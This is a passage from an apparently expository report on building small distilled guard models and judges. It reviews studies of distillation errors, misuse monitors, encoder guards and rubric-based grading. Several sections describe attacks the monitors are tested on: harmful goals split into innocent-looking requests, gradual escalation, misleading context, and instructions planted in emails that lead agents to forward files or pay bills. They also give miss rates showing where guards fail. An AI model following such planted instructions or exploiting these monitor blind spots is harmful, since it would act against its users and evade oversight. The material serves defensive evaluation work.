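Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) show in *Teacher's pet* that a student's extra errors are often spread unevenly over cases, so an average describes them poorly. They trained one image classifier on ordinary labels and another of the same size partly on a teacher's probabilities. Distillation raised average accuracy over 1,000 classes by 0.42 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.60 points. On census data, it raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered accuracy by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

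To find out why, they sorted the classes in another image dataset by the teacher's accuracy. On the harder half, the teacher was often confident and wrong, and the student learned this misplaced confidence. The student was usually even less accurate than the teacher on those classes.

Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, studied rare classes directly, using a dataset in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. In one experiment, ordinary distillation raised the student's overall accuracy from 30.6% to 31.4% but lowered its accuracy on the rarest third of classes from 4.7% to 3.4%. Three of the four teacher-student pairs showed this pattern, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the decline on rare classes.

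But distillation sometimes improves accuracy on rare classes. Kim found that it did so in all six comparisons on a larger dataset with a milder imbalance. Lukasik and colleagues saw the hardest class improve by 4.4 points in an unbalanced dataset with only ten classes. They suggest that a student can learn some classes from a few examples, so a developer can't tell from a harm's rarity alone whether the student will miss it.

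Other ways of shrinking a model have uneven effects too. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. An operator may also quantise a distilled student, as the Quickium researchers did with their Qwen model.

Hooker and colleagues removed half the weights of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%. But its accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Their test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so perhaps 120 of these changes were real. The test flagged 119 classes after one form of 8-bit quantisation and 58 after a milder form, which is close to the 50 expected by chance.

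They then asked people to describe images on which the pruned and full networks disagreed. About 44% of these images required a distinction between very similar categories, compared with 9% of other images. People also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of the others. Compression therefore did the most damage on close calls, some of which had no clear answer. For a guard, a close call might be a poisoning scene in a crime novel that contains slightly too much chemical detail.

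### Fidelity is different from correctness

All these differences would be losses if the teacher were always right. When there are only two verdicts and the models disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

$$P(\text{student wrong}) = P(\text{teacher wrong}) + P(\text{disagree, teacher right}) - P(\text{disagree, teacher wrong})$$

Each disagreement either adds an error or removes one. Suppose a teacher catches 800 of 1,000 harmful messages:

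| Student | Fidelity on these messages | New misses | Teacher's misses corrected | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Close copy | 98% | 20 | 0 | 780 |
| Loose copy | 90% | 40 | 60 | 820 |

The loose copy has the lowest fidelity and catches the most. Similarly, in the Quickium study, DistilBERT flagged 201 more harmful prompts than its teacher, which gave it higher recall. It also raised more false alarms, so not all of its disagreements with the teacher were improvements.

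The exact copy misses the same 200 messages as its teacher. If the teacher misses threats written in a certain slang, a faithful student will too, and a fidelity test will count each miss as a success. A cascade or random audit can't correct these misses if the teacher is also the reviewer, so an operator would learn more from people or from a large model of a different family.

Chen and Li (October 2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, measured how often fidelity is a misleading guide to rare-item recall. They studied recommender systems, which suggest items such as games or films, and did not address safety. They compared seven compressed models in each of seven settings. Fidelity was the share of the teacher's correct recommendations of rare items that the compressed model also made. Rare-item recall also counted correct recommendations that the teacher had missed.

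Faithfulness and rare-item recall ranked 23 of 147 pairs of models (15.6%) differently. In three of the seven settings, the most faithful model didn't have the highest rare-item recall. In two of these, a small model trained without a teacher had the highest. It found 8% and 22% more of the relevant rare items than the large teacher, and more than half of its correct rare recommendations were ones the teacher had missed.

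The more faithful model still had better rare-item recall in most pairs, and the 15.6% figure includes models that weren't distilled. Chen and Li planned 14 comparisons between distilled students and a quantised version of the teacher. They could confirm in only one of these that the less faithful model had better rare-item recall. Recommenders choose 20 items from a list of thousands, so the rate for guards could be quite different.

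In Chen and Li's experiments, distillation improved rare-item recall in the four settings where a small model trained without the teacher did much worse than the teacher. In the other three, the small model alone came close to the teacher or beat it, and distillation made it worse. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and offer it as a hypothesis. Before distilling, a guard developer with some human labels could test it with little effort by training the small model on those labels alone and comparing its recall on rare harms with the teacher's.

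### What better training can repair

Softer labels can reduce some of the unevenness by making the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the teacher's. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, distilled an image classifier at different temperatures, with higher temperatures giving softer labels, and compared the student's relative accuracy on 1,000 classes with the teacher's. The two differed significantly on 314 classes at a temperature of 2 and on 86 at a temperature of 10, not far above the 50 or so expected by chance.

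They also tested a hate-speech classifier, which is much closer to a guard. The student was DistilBERT, and it had to label posts as toxic or not. For each pair of models, they measured the gap between groups targeted in the posts, taking whichever was larger, the gap in recall or the gap in false-positive rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap by race, points | Gap by gender, points |
|---|---|---|---|
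| Teacher | 75.8% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Student without distillation | 73.3% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Student, temperature 1 | 73.6% | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Student, temperature 9 | 73.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the gap by race halved and the gap by gender fell below the teacher's. In the image experiments, the benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal and carry little information.

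*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) gives one reason soft labels help. If the teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones, the student's training loss varies less from example to example than it does with hard labels. For instance, if 60% of careful reviewers would call a message harmful, a soft label would be 0.6, while a hard label from a single reviewer would be 0 or 1 depending on who reviewed it.

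Soft labels can't correct a teacher that is confidently wrong. Raising the temperature moves a probability toward 0.5 but never past it. If the teacher gives a harmful prompt a 0.99 probability of being safe, a temperature of 4 lowers this to 0.76, which still teaches the student that the prompt is probably safe.

Several teachers can correct one another if they make different mistakes. Three teachers that each independently miss 20% of harmful messages will miss 10.4% by majority vote. If they all miss the same messages, the vote still misses 20%. Large models train on much of the same public text, so real teachers probably fall somewhere in between. The student may also fail to match the accuracy of a group of teachers. Stanton and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between the teachers and their student grew with the number of teachers.

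When a developer knows where the teacher is weak, changing the training objective can help. Kim adjusted the teacher's probabilities so that common and rare classes had equal total weight, and the student's accuracy on the rarest third of classes was 27.2%, compared with the teacher's 15.3%. A guard developer should be careful with this method because Kim's test set had equal numbers of every class. In real traffic, "safe" is by far the most common class, so giving harmful classes more weight is likely to raise false alarms, as it did in the Quickium study.

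Correct labels from people can remove an inherited error altogether. Lukasik and colleagues did this by letting $\alpha$, the weight on the teacher's probabilities in the distillation loss, differ from class to class. In classes where the teacher did badly on held-out examples, the student learned more from the correct labels. In many of their tests, this kept most of the gain in average accuracy and improved accuracy on the weakest classes.

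Somebody has to find the teacher's errors before they can be corrected. The Quickium researchers could restore the missing personal-information labels because one of their datasets consisted entirely of personal information. Missed examples are harder to find when they are scattered through ordinary messages. If the teacher misses a type of fraud that makes up 0.1% of the training prompts, a person who checks 1,000 prompts at random will see one example on average and has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

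These repairs all improve the labels on prompts that the developer already has. If the training data contains nothing like a new type of fraud, there are no labels to soften or correct, and no relevant prompts for better teachers to vote on. The developer has to collect or write examples of the fraud first. Until then, a perfect score on the old test doesn't show whether the student will catch it.

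## Where small models miss nuance and new threats

A small distilled model may still catch a fraud that was missing from its training data if the fraud resembles something it learned. Supporters of large models expect a distilled model to miss most new threats, while supporters of distillation reply that a large model might miss them too. An operator needs to know what caused a particular miss to tell which side is right about it.

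Suppose a small guard model approves a conversation in which someone is planning to defraud an elderly relative. The guard may have received only the last message, which asks for help wording a polite letter. A larger model would make the same mistake with the same input, so the operator should give the guard the whole conversation. If the guard did receive the whole conversation and was trained on similar cases, it may have lacked the capacity to connect remarks that were far apart, and a larger model would help. If the training data contained no fraud of this kind, the developer needs examples of it or a model that can work from a written description.

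Researchers can separate these causes by changing the input, the model size or the training data while keeping the other two the same. Few studies do this cleanly, but some come close.

### Evidence missing from the input

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) varied how much a monitor could see. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, the agent reads something, such as an email, that contains a malicious instruction, and may follow it. Most of the monitors are general language models that rate how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10.

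One monitor was Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. When it saw only the agent's current message, it caught 78.4% of the runs with a split-up goal, at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%. When it saw the whole history, it caught 94.3%. For planted instructions, the figure rose from 81.5% to 99.7%. Gemma rated the agent's current action in both conditions, so the gain came from the history. Only the history shows whether the user or a planted email asked an agent to forward a file to a stranger, because the agent may use the same words in both cases.

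These recall figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same runs used for scoring. Gemma also wrote the agents' messages in the transcripts, although the researchers repeated the main comparisons with other models. Reading the history also takes more compute. In a run of 50 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each message processes about 25 times as much text as one that reads each message once.

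Even with the full history, these monitors often failed to distinguish an agent that did something harmful from one that refused. The researchers copied the harmful runs and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies on most of the ten models tested. The researchers counted these as false alarms, though some operators would want to know about a user who made such a request.

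### A small encoder and a larger one

In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (June 2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers trained and tested two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, to recognise harmful answers when given only the last prompt and answer of a conversation. They collected 563,216 pairs of prompts and answers for training by sending 9,968 prompts to 16 language models, either directly or as part of an attack over several turns. Some attacks split the request into parts, some escalated gradually, and some surrounded it with a misleading context.

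Seven judges labelled each pair, and the majority decided. The judges often disagreed. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.22. Kappa was 0.23 for the seven judges and 0.095 for requests split into parts. Two judges that ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions had a kappa of 0.033. The encoders were therefore trained on a vote among judges that applied quite different standards of harm.

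Jeon and colleagues tested the encoders on 42,899 answers that four recent models gave to prompts from two other benchmarks. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each encoder missed, along with three of the judges:

| Model | All answers flagged | Missed: direct request | Missed: misleading context | Missed: gradual escalation | Missed: split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M encoder | 4.8% | 30.5% | 39.3% | 33.2% | 50.6% |
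| 400M encoder | 13.4% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 3.5% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 7.3% | 9.3% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge | 25.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The smaller encoder did worst on requests split into parts, which the researchers attribute to it not seeing the earlier turns. But the larger encoder didn't see them either, and it missed only 11.6% of these answers, its lowest miss rate for any attack. A larger model can't use evidence missing from its input, so either the final exchange usually contained enough clues or the larger encoder flagged answers more readily.

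The larger encoder flagged almost three times as many answers as the smaller one, so its lower miss rate may come partly from the threshold. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.929, compared with 0.939 for the smaller encoder. These figures cover all the attacks together, so the larger encoder may still be better at requests split into parts. But an operator who wants its low miss rate should first try lowering the smaller encoder's threshold.

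The absolute scores are doubtful because the labels, as described, don't match the published results. Jeon and colleagues write that the test labels come from the two benchmarks and describe the prompts, not the answers. Nearly all of those prompts are harmful, so about 93% of the rows should be labelled harmful. But the larger encoder's results imply a share of only about 4.8% (precision × share flagged / recall, or 0.304 × 13.4% / 0.854). That is a plausible share of harmful answers from models that refuse most such requests, so the labels may describe the answers instead. If the judges helped to assign them, the judges' scores are inflated.

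With that caution, the GPT-4o-mini judge, a general model, did better on the same cases. It missed about as many of the split requests as the larger encoder but flagged roughly half as many answers overall. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama Guard 4 is far larger than either encoder and missed about two thirds of the harmful answers.

The encoders scored much higher on answers where the judges mostly agreed. F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.800 for the smaller encoder and from 0.449 to 0.894 for the larger one. The researchers conclude that noisy labels limit performance more than encoder design. But removing the disputed answers probably also removes those that need the most judgment, so the encoders may do well only on easy cases.

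On a machine with eight older graphics processors, the smaller encoder handled 245 cases a second in batches of eight, while Llama Guard 4 handled 1.3, a 187-fold difference. One case at a time, the encoder was about 58 times as fast. The researchers did not time the judges that outscored the encoders.

### How much capacity a guard needs

Pramod and colleagues give better evidence about the effect of model size. They used models from one family, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, as monitors without training them for the task. On planted instructions, AUROC rose from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.98 for the largest when the monitor had the full history and judged the agent's actions. On split-up goals, even the smallest scored at least 0.90. A small model may therefore have enough capacity to detect one threat but not another.

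A small model may also have enough capacity for each threat separately but not for all of them together. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that different harms need different dividing lines between safe and unsafe, and that training one guard on all of them blurs these lines, a problem they call task interference. For instance, an agent that deletes emails without permission has done something unsafe, but the record may contain nothing that looks like hate speech or a cyberattack.

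To study it, they gathered 32,460 conversations and agent records from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo and relabelled them under 15 kinds of harm. They then built RouteGuard, in which a router sends each case to one or more of five experts. Each expert has 0.6 billion parameters and covers one group of harms. The table compares the experts with single guards trained on everything, using macro-F1 within each group:

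| Group of harms | Expert, 0.6B | Single guard, 0.6B | Single guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

Narrowing the task raised the agent safety score by 13.8 points, while making the guard 13 times larger raised it by 2.5. For social risks, making the guard larger helped more than narrowing the task, and the large single guard did best. Interference is therefore a serious problem for agent records and a smaller one elsewhere.

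The complete system gained much less than you would expect from the agent-safety row. With an 8-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard had a macro-F1 of 71.0 over all 15 harms, compared with 70.5 for a single guard of that size. One likely reason is that an expert can't help when the router sends the case elsewhere. The gain was larger with a 0.6-billion-parameter router (67.8 against 62.7), although that system stores six models of this size instead of one.

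GuardZoo can't show whether a large general model would do better, because Mo and colleagues didn't score one. They used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the cases and kept a label only if all three agreed on the verdict and the exact categories. People decided the other 38% of cases. So much disagreement suggests the categories are difficult for these models too.

### Judges that learned one task

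Some misses have more to do with what a model was trained on than with its size. An early demonstration is Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, who tested four judges fine-tuned from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each judge's developers had reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on tests that resembled the training data. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on the other judges' tests as well:

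| Judge | JudgeLM's test, accuracy | PandaLM's test, accuracy | Auto-J's test, agreement | Prometheus's test, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Performance fell most when the form of the question changed. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and it did very badly when it had to choose the better of two. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Judges trained to compare answers did better on one another's tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. GPT-4 did well throughout, although it had an advantage on two of the tests because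 an earlier version of it had supplied the labels.

The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped following instructions. On ToxicChat, Auto-J had an F1 of 52.2 and Prometheus 58.1 when told to judge toxicity, against 82.8 for GPT-4. With their original instructions, which don't mention toxicity, Auto-J scored 51.2 and Prometheus 61.9. In another test, the worse of two answers was often longer or more fluent. The four judges picked the better answer 17% to 47% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

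Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To support this, they trained an encoder about a twentieth of their size on the same data. It was right 81.3% of the time on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model with the same training, and the two agreed with each other much more often than either agreed with GPT-4. On Auto-J's test, the encoder did much worse than the larger model, probably because many cases were too long for its input.

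These judges and GPT-4 are old now, and developers have since trained models on many different policies or rubrics to teach them to follow whichever one is in the input. Variety alone doesn't guarantee this, since Prometheus had already been trained on thousands of scoring criteria and still failed on ToxicChat. NVIDIA's small guard models, which take the policy as input, did much better with unfamiliar rules, but newer guards of this type can still fail when the input looks different.

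### From chat to agent records

*UniGuard* compares guards on three benchmarks that differ from ordinary chat. ATBench contains records of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with policies that change from case to case. The table gives F1 for guards with different kinds of training:

| Model | Trained mainly on | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
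|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | User-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | The same cases in several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
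| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard is the best model in the table on its own benchmark and the worst on ATBench, although both benchmarks consist of agent records. It learned to compare a record with a policy, which is a different task from recognising harm in general. DynaGuard, trained on many user-written policies, generalised better but scored 22 points below GPT-5.2 on PolicyGuardBench.

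The chat guards failed on ATBench at every size, while GPT-5.2 did far better on the same cases without any special training. To close the gap, the researchers had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, as a single agent's records and as the records of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on about 8,500 examples. It matched GPT-5.2 on ATBench, and its scores on standard chat benchmarks changed by about one point or less.

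The examples account for only part of this gain. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the guard scored 46.7 on ATBench. The rest of the gain came mostly from a training term that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats and pushes apart those of different cases. Starting from a guard of 4 or 8 billion parameters added at most about one point on any of the three benchmarks. The chat guard therefore failed on agent records mostly because of its training rather than its size. Size or general ability may matter more on PolicyGuardBench, where the new guard still scored 17 points below GPT-5.2.

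A guard can match GPT-5.2 on ATBench and still be unreliable. On a test where half the cases are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67. Benchmark comparisons also depend on how each team sets up the input. Qwen3Guard does fairly well on DynaBench here, but Feng and colleagues found that a larger version caught almost none of DynaBench's violations.

Unfamiliar formats also make a guard's confidence less trustworthy, which matters if a cascade uses that confidence to decide which cases to send to a larger model. On ATBench, the gap between the original guard's confidence and its accuracy averaged 49 points. Adding a training term that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence helped reduce this gap to 8 points. The researchers set a confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases itself. At that threshold, the guard trained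 without the extra term would have decided only 34% of ATBench cases, compared with 73% for the guard trained with it.

### New sources and missing categories

A guard can also fail when the format is familiar but the messages come from a new source. Mo and colleagues trained guards without two of GuardZoo's nine sources, then tested them on those two. On familiar sources, RouteGuard and fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had all scored between 70 and 72 for naming the right harms. On the new sources, RouteGuard scored 53.0, Llama Guard 3 scored 46.4 and Qwen3Guard scored 23.1, which was worse than the 34.6 scored by a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

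Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a leading guard model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The model may have trained on some of the public prompts, which would explain part of the fall.

Some threats don't fit any of a guard's categories. Pramod and colleagues point out that the guards they tested, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, have no category for an agent that follows a planted instruction. Such an agent might pay a bill its user never mentioned, and a guard that checks for violence, hate or self-harm would not flag the payment.

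A general model can fail in the same way if it is instructed to judge the wrong thing. When Gemma read the whole history and judged the intent of the tasks in it, its AUROC on planted instructions was 0.521, about the same as guessing. When it judged the agent's actions, it scored 0.985. Judging intent is especially unhelpful on this benchmark because the harmless runs also contain the planted instruction and differ only in that the agent ignores it. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, as models in the family from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters all scored between 0.58 and 0.71 when judging intent. The operator of a general model can fix this by rewriting the instructions, while a guard that has learned a fixed set of categories usually needs more training.

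RouteGuard's design makes that training easier. When a new harm appears, the developer trains one more expert, leaves the existing ones unchanged and updates the router with a fifth of the data from all the harms. When Mo and colleagues instead fine-tuned a single guard on each new group of harms in turn, it became worse at naming the specific harms in a case. Both methods still need labelled examples of the new harm.

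## How to tell whether a task is narrow enough to distil

Most of the failures described so far became apparent only after someone had trained the guard, but an operator would rather predict them. Supporters of distillation say that small models do well on narrow tasks but seldom say what makes a task narrow. The length of the question is a poor guide. The answer to "Did the agent exceed its authority?" may depend on an employer's rules and last week's emails. The equally short question "Did the model refuse?" can nearly always be answered from the request and the reply, whether the request was about fraud or self-harm.

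A task is narrow enough to distil if the correct verdict depends on a few things, the input contains all of them, and each appears many times in the training examples. An operator can check most of this before training. Studies of rubrics are a good place to start, because a rubric states what the verdict on a broad question should depend on.

### What a rubric does for a weaker judge

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) argues that a judge needs very little intelligence once it has a good rubric. The study used two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. All six versions answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each version then graded all six sets of answers, a blank answer sheet and the official answers three times each, for a total of 3,456 grades.

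Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the marks a model earned as a writer by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the marks it gave as a judge by at most 0.006. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same grades as the cheap models.

The 95.6% figure depends partly on how much the answers differed. On six questions with no published rubric, the judges disagreed about as much as they did on most of the others, but they gave every answer nearly the same score. Lin's reliability measure is 1 when judges are interchangeable and 0 when the score depends only on who graded. It was 0.466 on those six questions and above 0.94 on the rest. Similarly, an operator who compares judges on obviously harmful and obviously harmless messages will find that they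 agree, so the comparison needs to include some borderline messages.

Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions to see which parts mattered. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer, without the criteria or the descriptions of each level. Without any of these, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter. The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

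Safety policies seldom come with an answer key. A policy may forbid help with making weapons, but it can't list everything a harmful reply might contain. Lin's result therefore carries over best to safety questions that have something like an answer key, such as whether the refund an agent claims to have made is in the database, or whether a listing names a medicine on a banned list.

Most other safety questions are more like the exam essays. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another even when the rubric had 26 levels. No people graded the essays, so Lin can't say whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. The cheap judges are small only in comparison with frontier models, so the study doesn't show how a judge with one or two billion parameters would do.

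### Smaller judges need finer criteria

In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) used a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a larger model to write a separate rubric for each question, and rewarded it when its rubric helped the small judge score the better of two answers higher. When the same judge applied both sets of rubrics on a public test of choosing the better answer, the trained model's rubrics did 25.7% better than rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

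*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubrics that became more specific during training. In one example, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". A small judge can apply the second version by looking for a number. Shan and Shao infer that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger judges can cope with coarser criteria.

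The criterion about the perimeter contains the official answer, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Lin, who found that detailed criteria added nothing. In both studies, the judges did better with information about what a correct answer looks like, and it made little difference whether that information came as an answer or as a criterion. Safety policy writers can often provide some of this information. For example, "the reply names a specific website that sells stolen cards" is much easier for a small model to check than "the reply gives meaningful help with fraud".

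Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský (2027), in *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*, measured how much this matters from one criterion to the next. Teams of Czech students wrote reports on a simulated phishing attack, and four small models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters graded 35 teams' work without any fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models gave the same score as the instructors:

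| Criterion | Small models | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The summary says that the team disabled the phishing site | 86–97% | 89% |
| The advisory gives the phishing sender's address | 74–94% | 83% |
| The summary covers the incident reports that the team received | 69–71% | 46% |
| The advisory has all its sections, with meaningful content | 29–54% | 40% |

The small models did well when they had to find a particular fact and badly when they had to judge a whole document. The 120-billion-parameter model did badly on the same criteria, so a larger judge would not have solved the problem. The last criterion was harder partly because it had three possible scores, while the others had two. It also combined two tasks, which an instructor could separate into six checks for the title, date, audience, summary, recommendations and references, and one question about whether the content is good.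 A small model could probably handle the six checks.

### Training helps most on familiar rubrics

None of those small judges was trained for the task. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained ones. The researchers asked a model with 1.7 billion parameters whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. Its written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443 against GPT-4o's, while a probe trained on the same model's activations scored 0.835. The small model had apparently computed much of what it needed for the verdict but could not reliably express it in writing.

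The researchers then used the probe to train another model, rewarding answers that the probe scored highly. That model's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge replaced the probe, the score reached only 0.594 and the judging took 10.7 times as long. The comparison is probably biased towards the probe, because GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and also did the final grading.

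The probe was less accurate on unfamiliar material. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741 on answers written by two other models. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, while a probe trained on medical rubrics scored 0.782. The researchers warn that safety-critical settings may need further calibration and validation.

Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) report a similar pattern for *RubriX*, their company's 8-billion-parameter rubric judge. On new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, RubriX chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial general-purpose judge. But Jev was the most accurate judge on six of eight sets of human labels with other kinds of rubric.

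RubriX separately converts the answer and each level of the rubric into lists of numbers, then picks the level whose list is most similar to the answer's. This makes it fast, at about 28 milliseconds per verdict however long the rubric is. But because it never processes the answer and the rubric together, it has limited ability to check a specific fact against the rubric. That kind of checking helped the judges in Lin's study and in EvoLM.

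### When people disagree about the answer

A developer also needs to know how well any judge could do. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) describes how LinkedIn distilled a judge that grades search results from 0 to 4. People disagree about search relevance in much the same way as they disagree about safety. For example, a search for an entry-level data analyst job might return a listing that requires up to two years of experience but isn't labelled entry-level. Experts can reasonably differ on what grade that result deserves.

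The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that treats a near miss as a smaller error:

| Agreement between | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher and experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student and experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The teacher, an OpenAI reasoning model, cost 92 times as much to run as the 8-billion-parameter student, which scored only 0.04 lower in each kind of search. Two experts reach only 0.78, as the top row shows. Without that row, a developer might mistake 0.72 for a poor result and spend months trying to improve it.

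A task can look too broad to distil when the real problem is a badly written policy. LinkedIn treats disagreement between experts as a sign that the policy may be unclear. The experts discuss the case, decide whether someone misread the policy or the policy left a gap, and rewrite the policy if necessary. Before distillation, four rounds of clarifying policies and correcting labels raised the teacher's agreement with experts on people search from 0.67 to 0.77. The experts had made some of the errors themselves, often because they missed evidence in long documents that the teacher found.

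### Seven things to measure

The evidence so far suggests seven criteria for deciding whether to distil. The list is not an established standard, and no study has tested it as a whole. Three look like requirements. If one of the other four isn't met, a developer can usually compensate by spending more money or changing the design.

| Criterion | How to measure it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people agree when they use the policy | Have at least two people label the same few hundred cases separately, and compute kappa for each category | Required |
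| The input contains the evidence | Have people label cases from the student's input alone, then from the full record, and count the verdicts that change | Required |
| A miss is tolerable, or a later check catches it | Estimate the extra misses per month, the harm from each, and the share that a later check would stop in time | Required |
| The teacher is consistent | Reword the policy and the cases without changing their meaning, count the verdicts that change, and compare with a second teacher | Tradable for human labels |
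| The policy changes slowly | Label a fixed sample under last year's policy and this year's, and count the verdicts that differ | Tradable for retraining costs, or for a student that reads the policy |
| Every category has enough positives | Count the confirmed harmful examples in each category, leaving out near-duplicates | Tradable for the cost of finding or writing more |
| Accuracy levels off as labels are added | Train on larger and larger samples, and plot the accuracy for each category | Tradable for more labels or a larger student |

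OpenAI's conditions for preferring its reasoning model are close to the reverse of several of these.

If trained people can't agree on the labels, the student has no consistent standard to learn. Kappa measures their agreement better than raw agreement does, because raw agreement looks high whenever harm is rare. The sample should contain a much higher share of suspected violations than ordinary traffic, so that there are enough to compare. LinkedIn aimed for a kappa of at least 0.7 between student and experts, a common threshold, but no single threshold suits every task. A developer learns more by checking how closely the student agrees with people compared with how closely people agree with one another.

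As the emailed contract showed, missing evidence limits accuracy whatever the training. If $x$ is an input, $p(x)$ is how often it occurs and $y$ is the correct verdict, the best accuracy any model can reach from that input is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_x p(x)\,\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

At best, the student model can choose the verdict that is most often correct for each input. If people change 8% of their verdicts after seeing the full record, a student without that record will probably be right at most about 92% of the time. The operator can often fix this by giving the student more of the conversation or the relevant records, and should then measure again.

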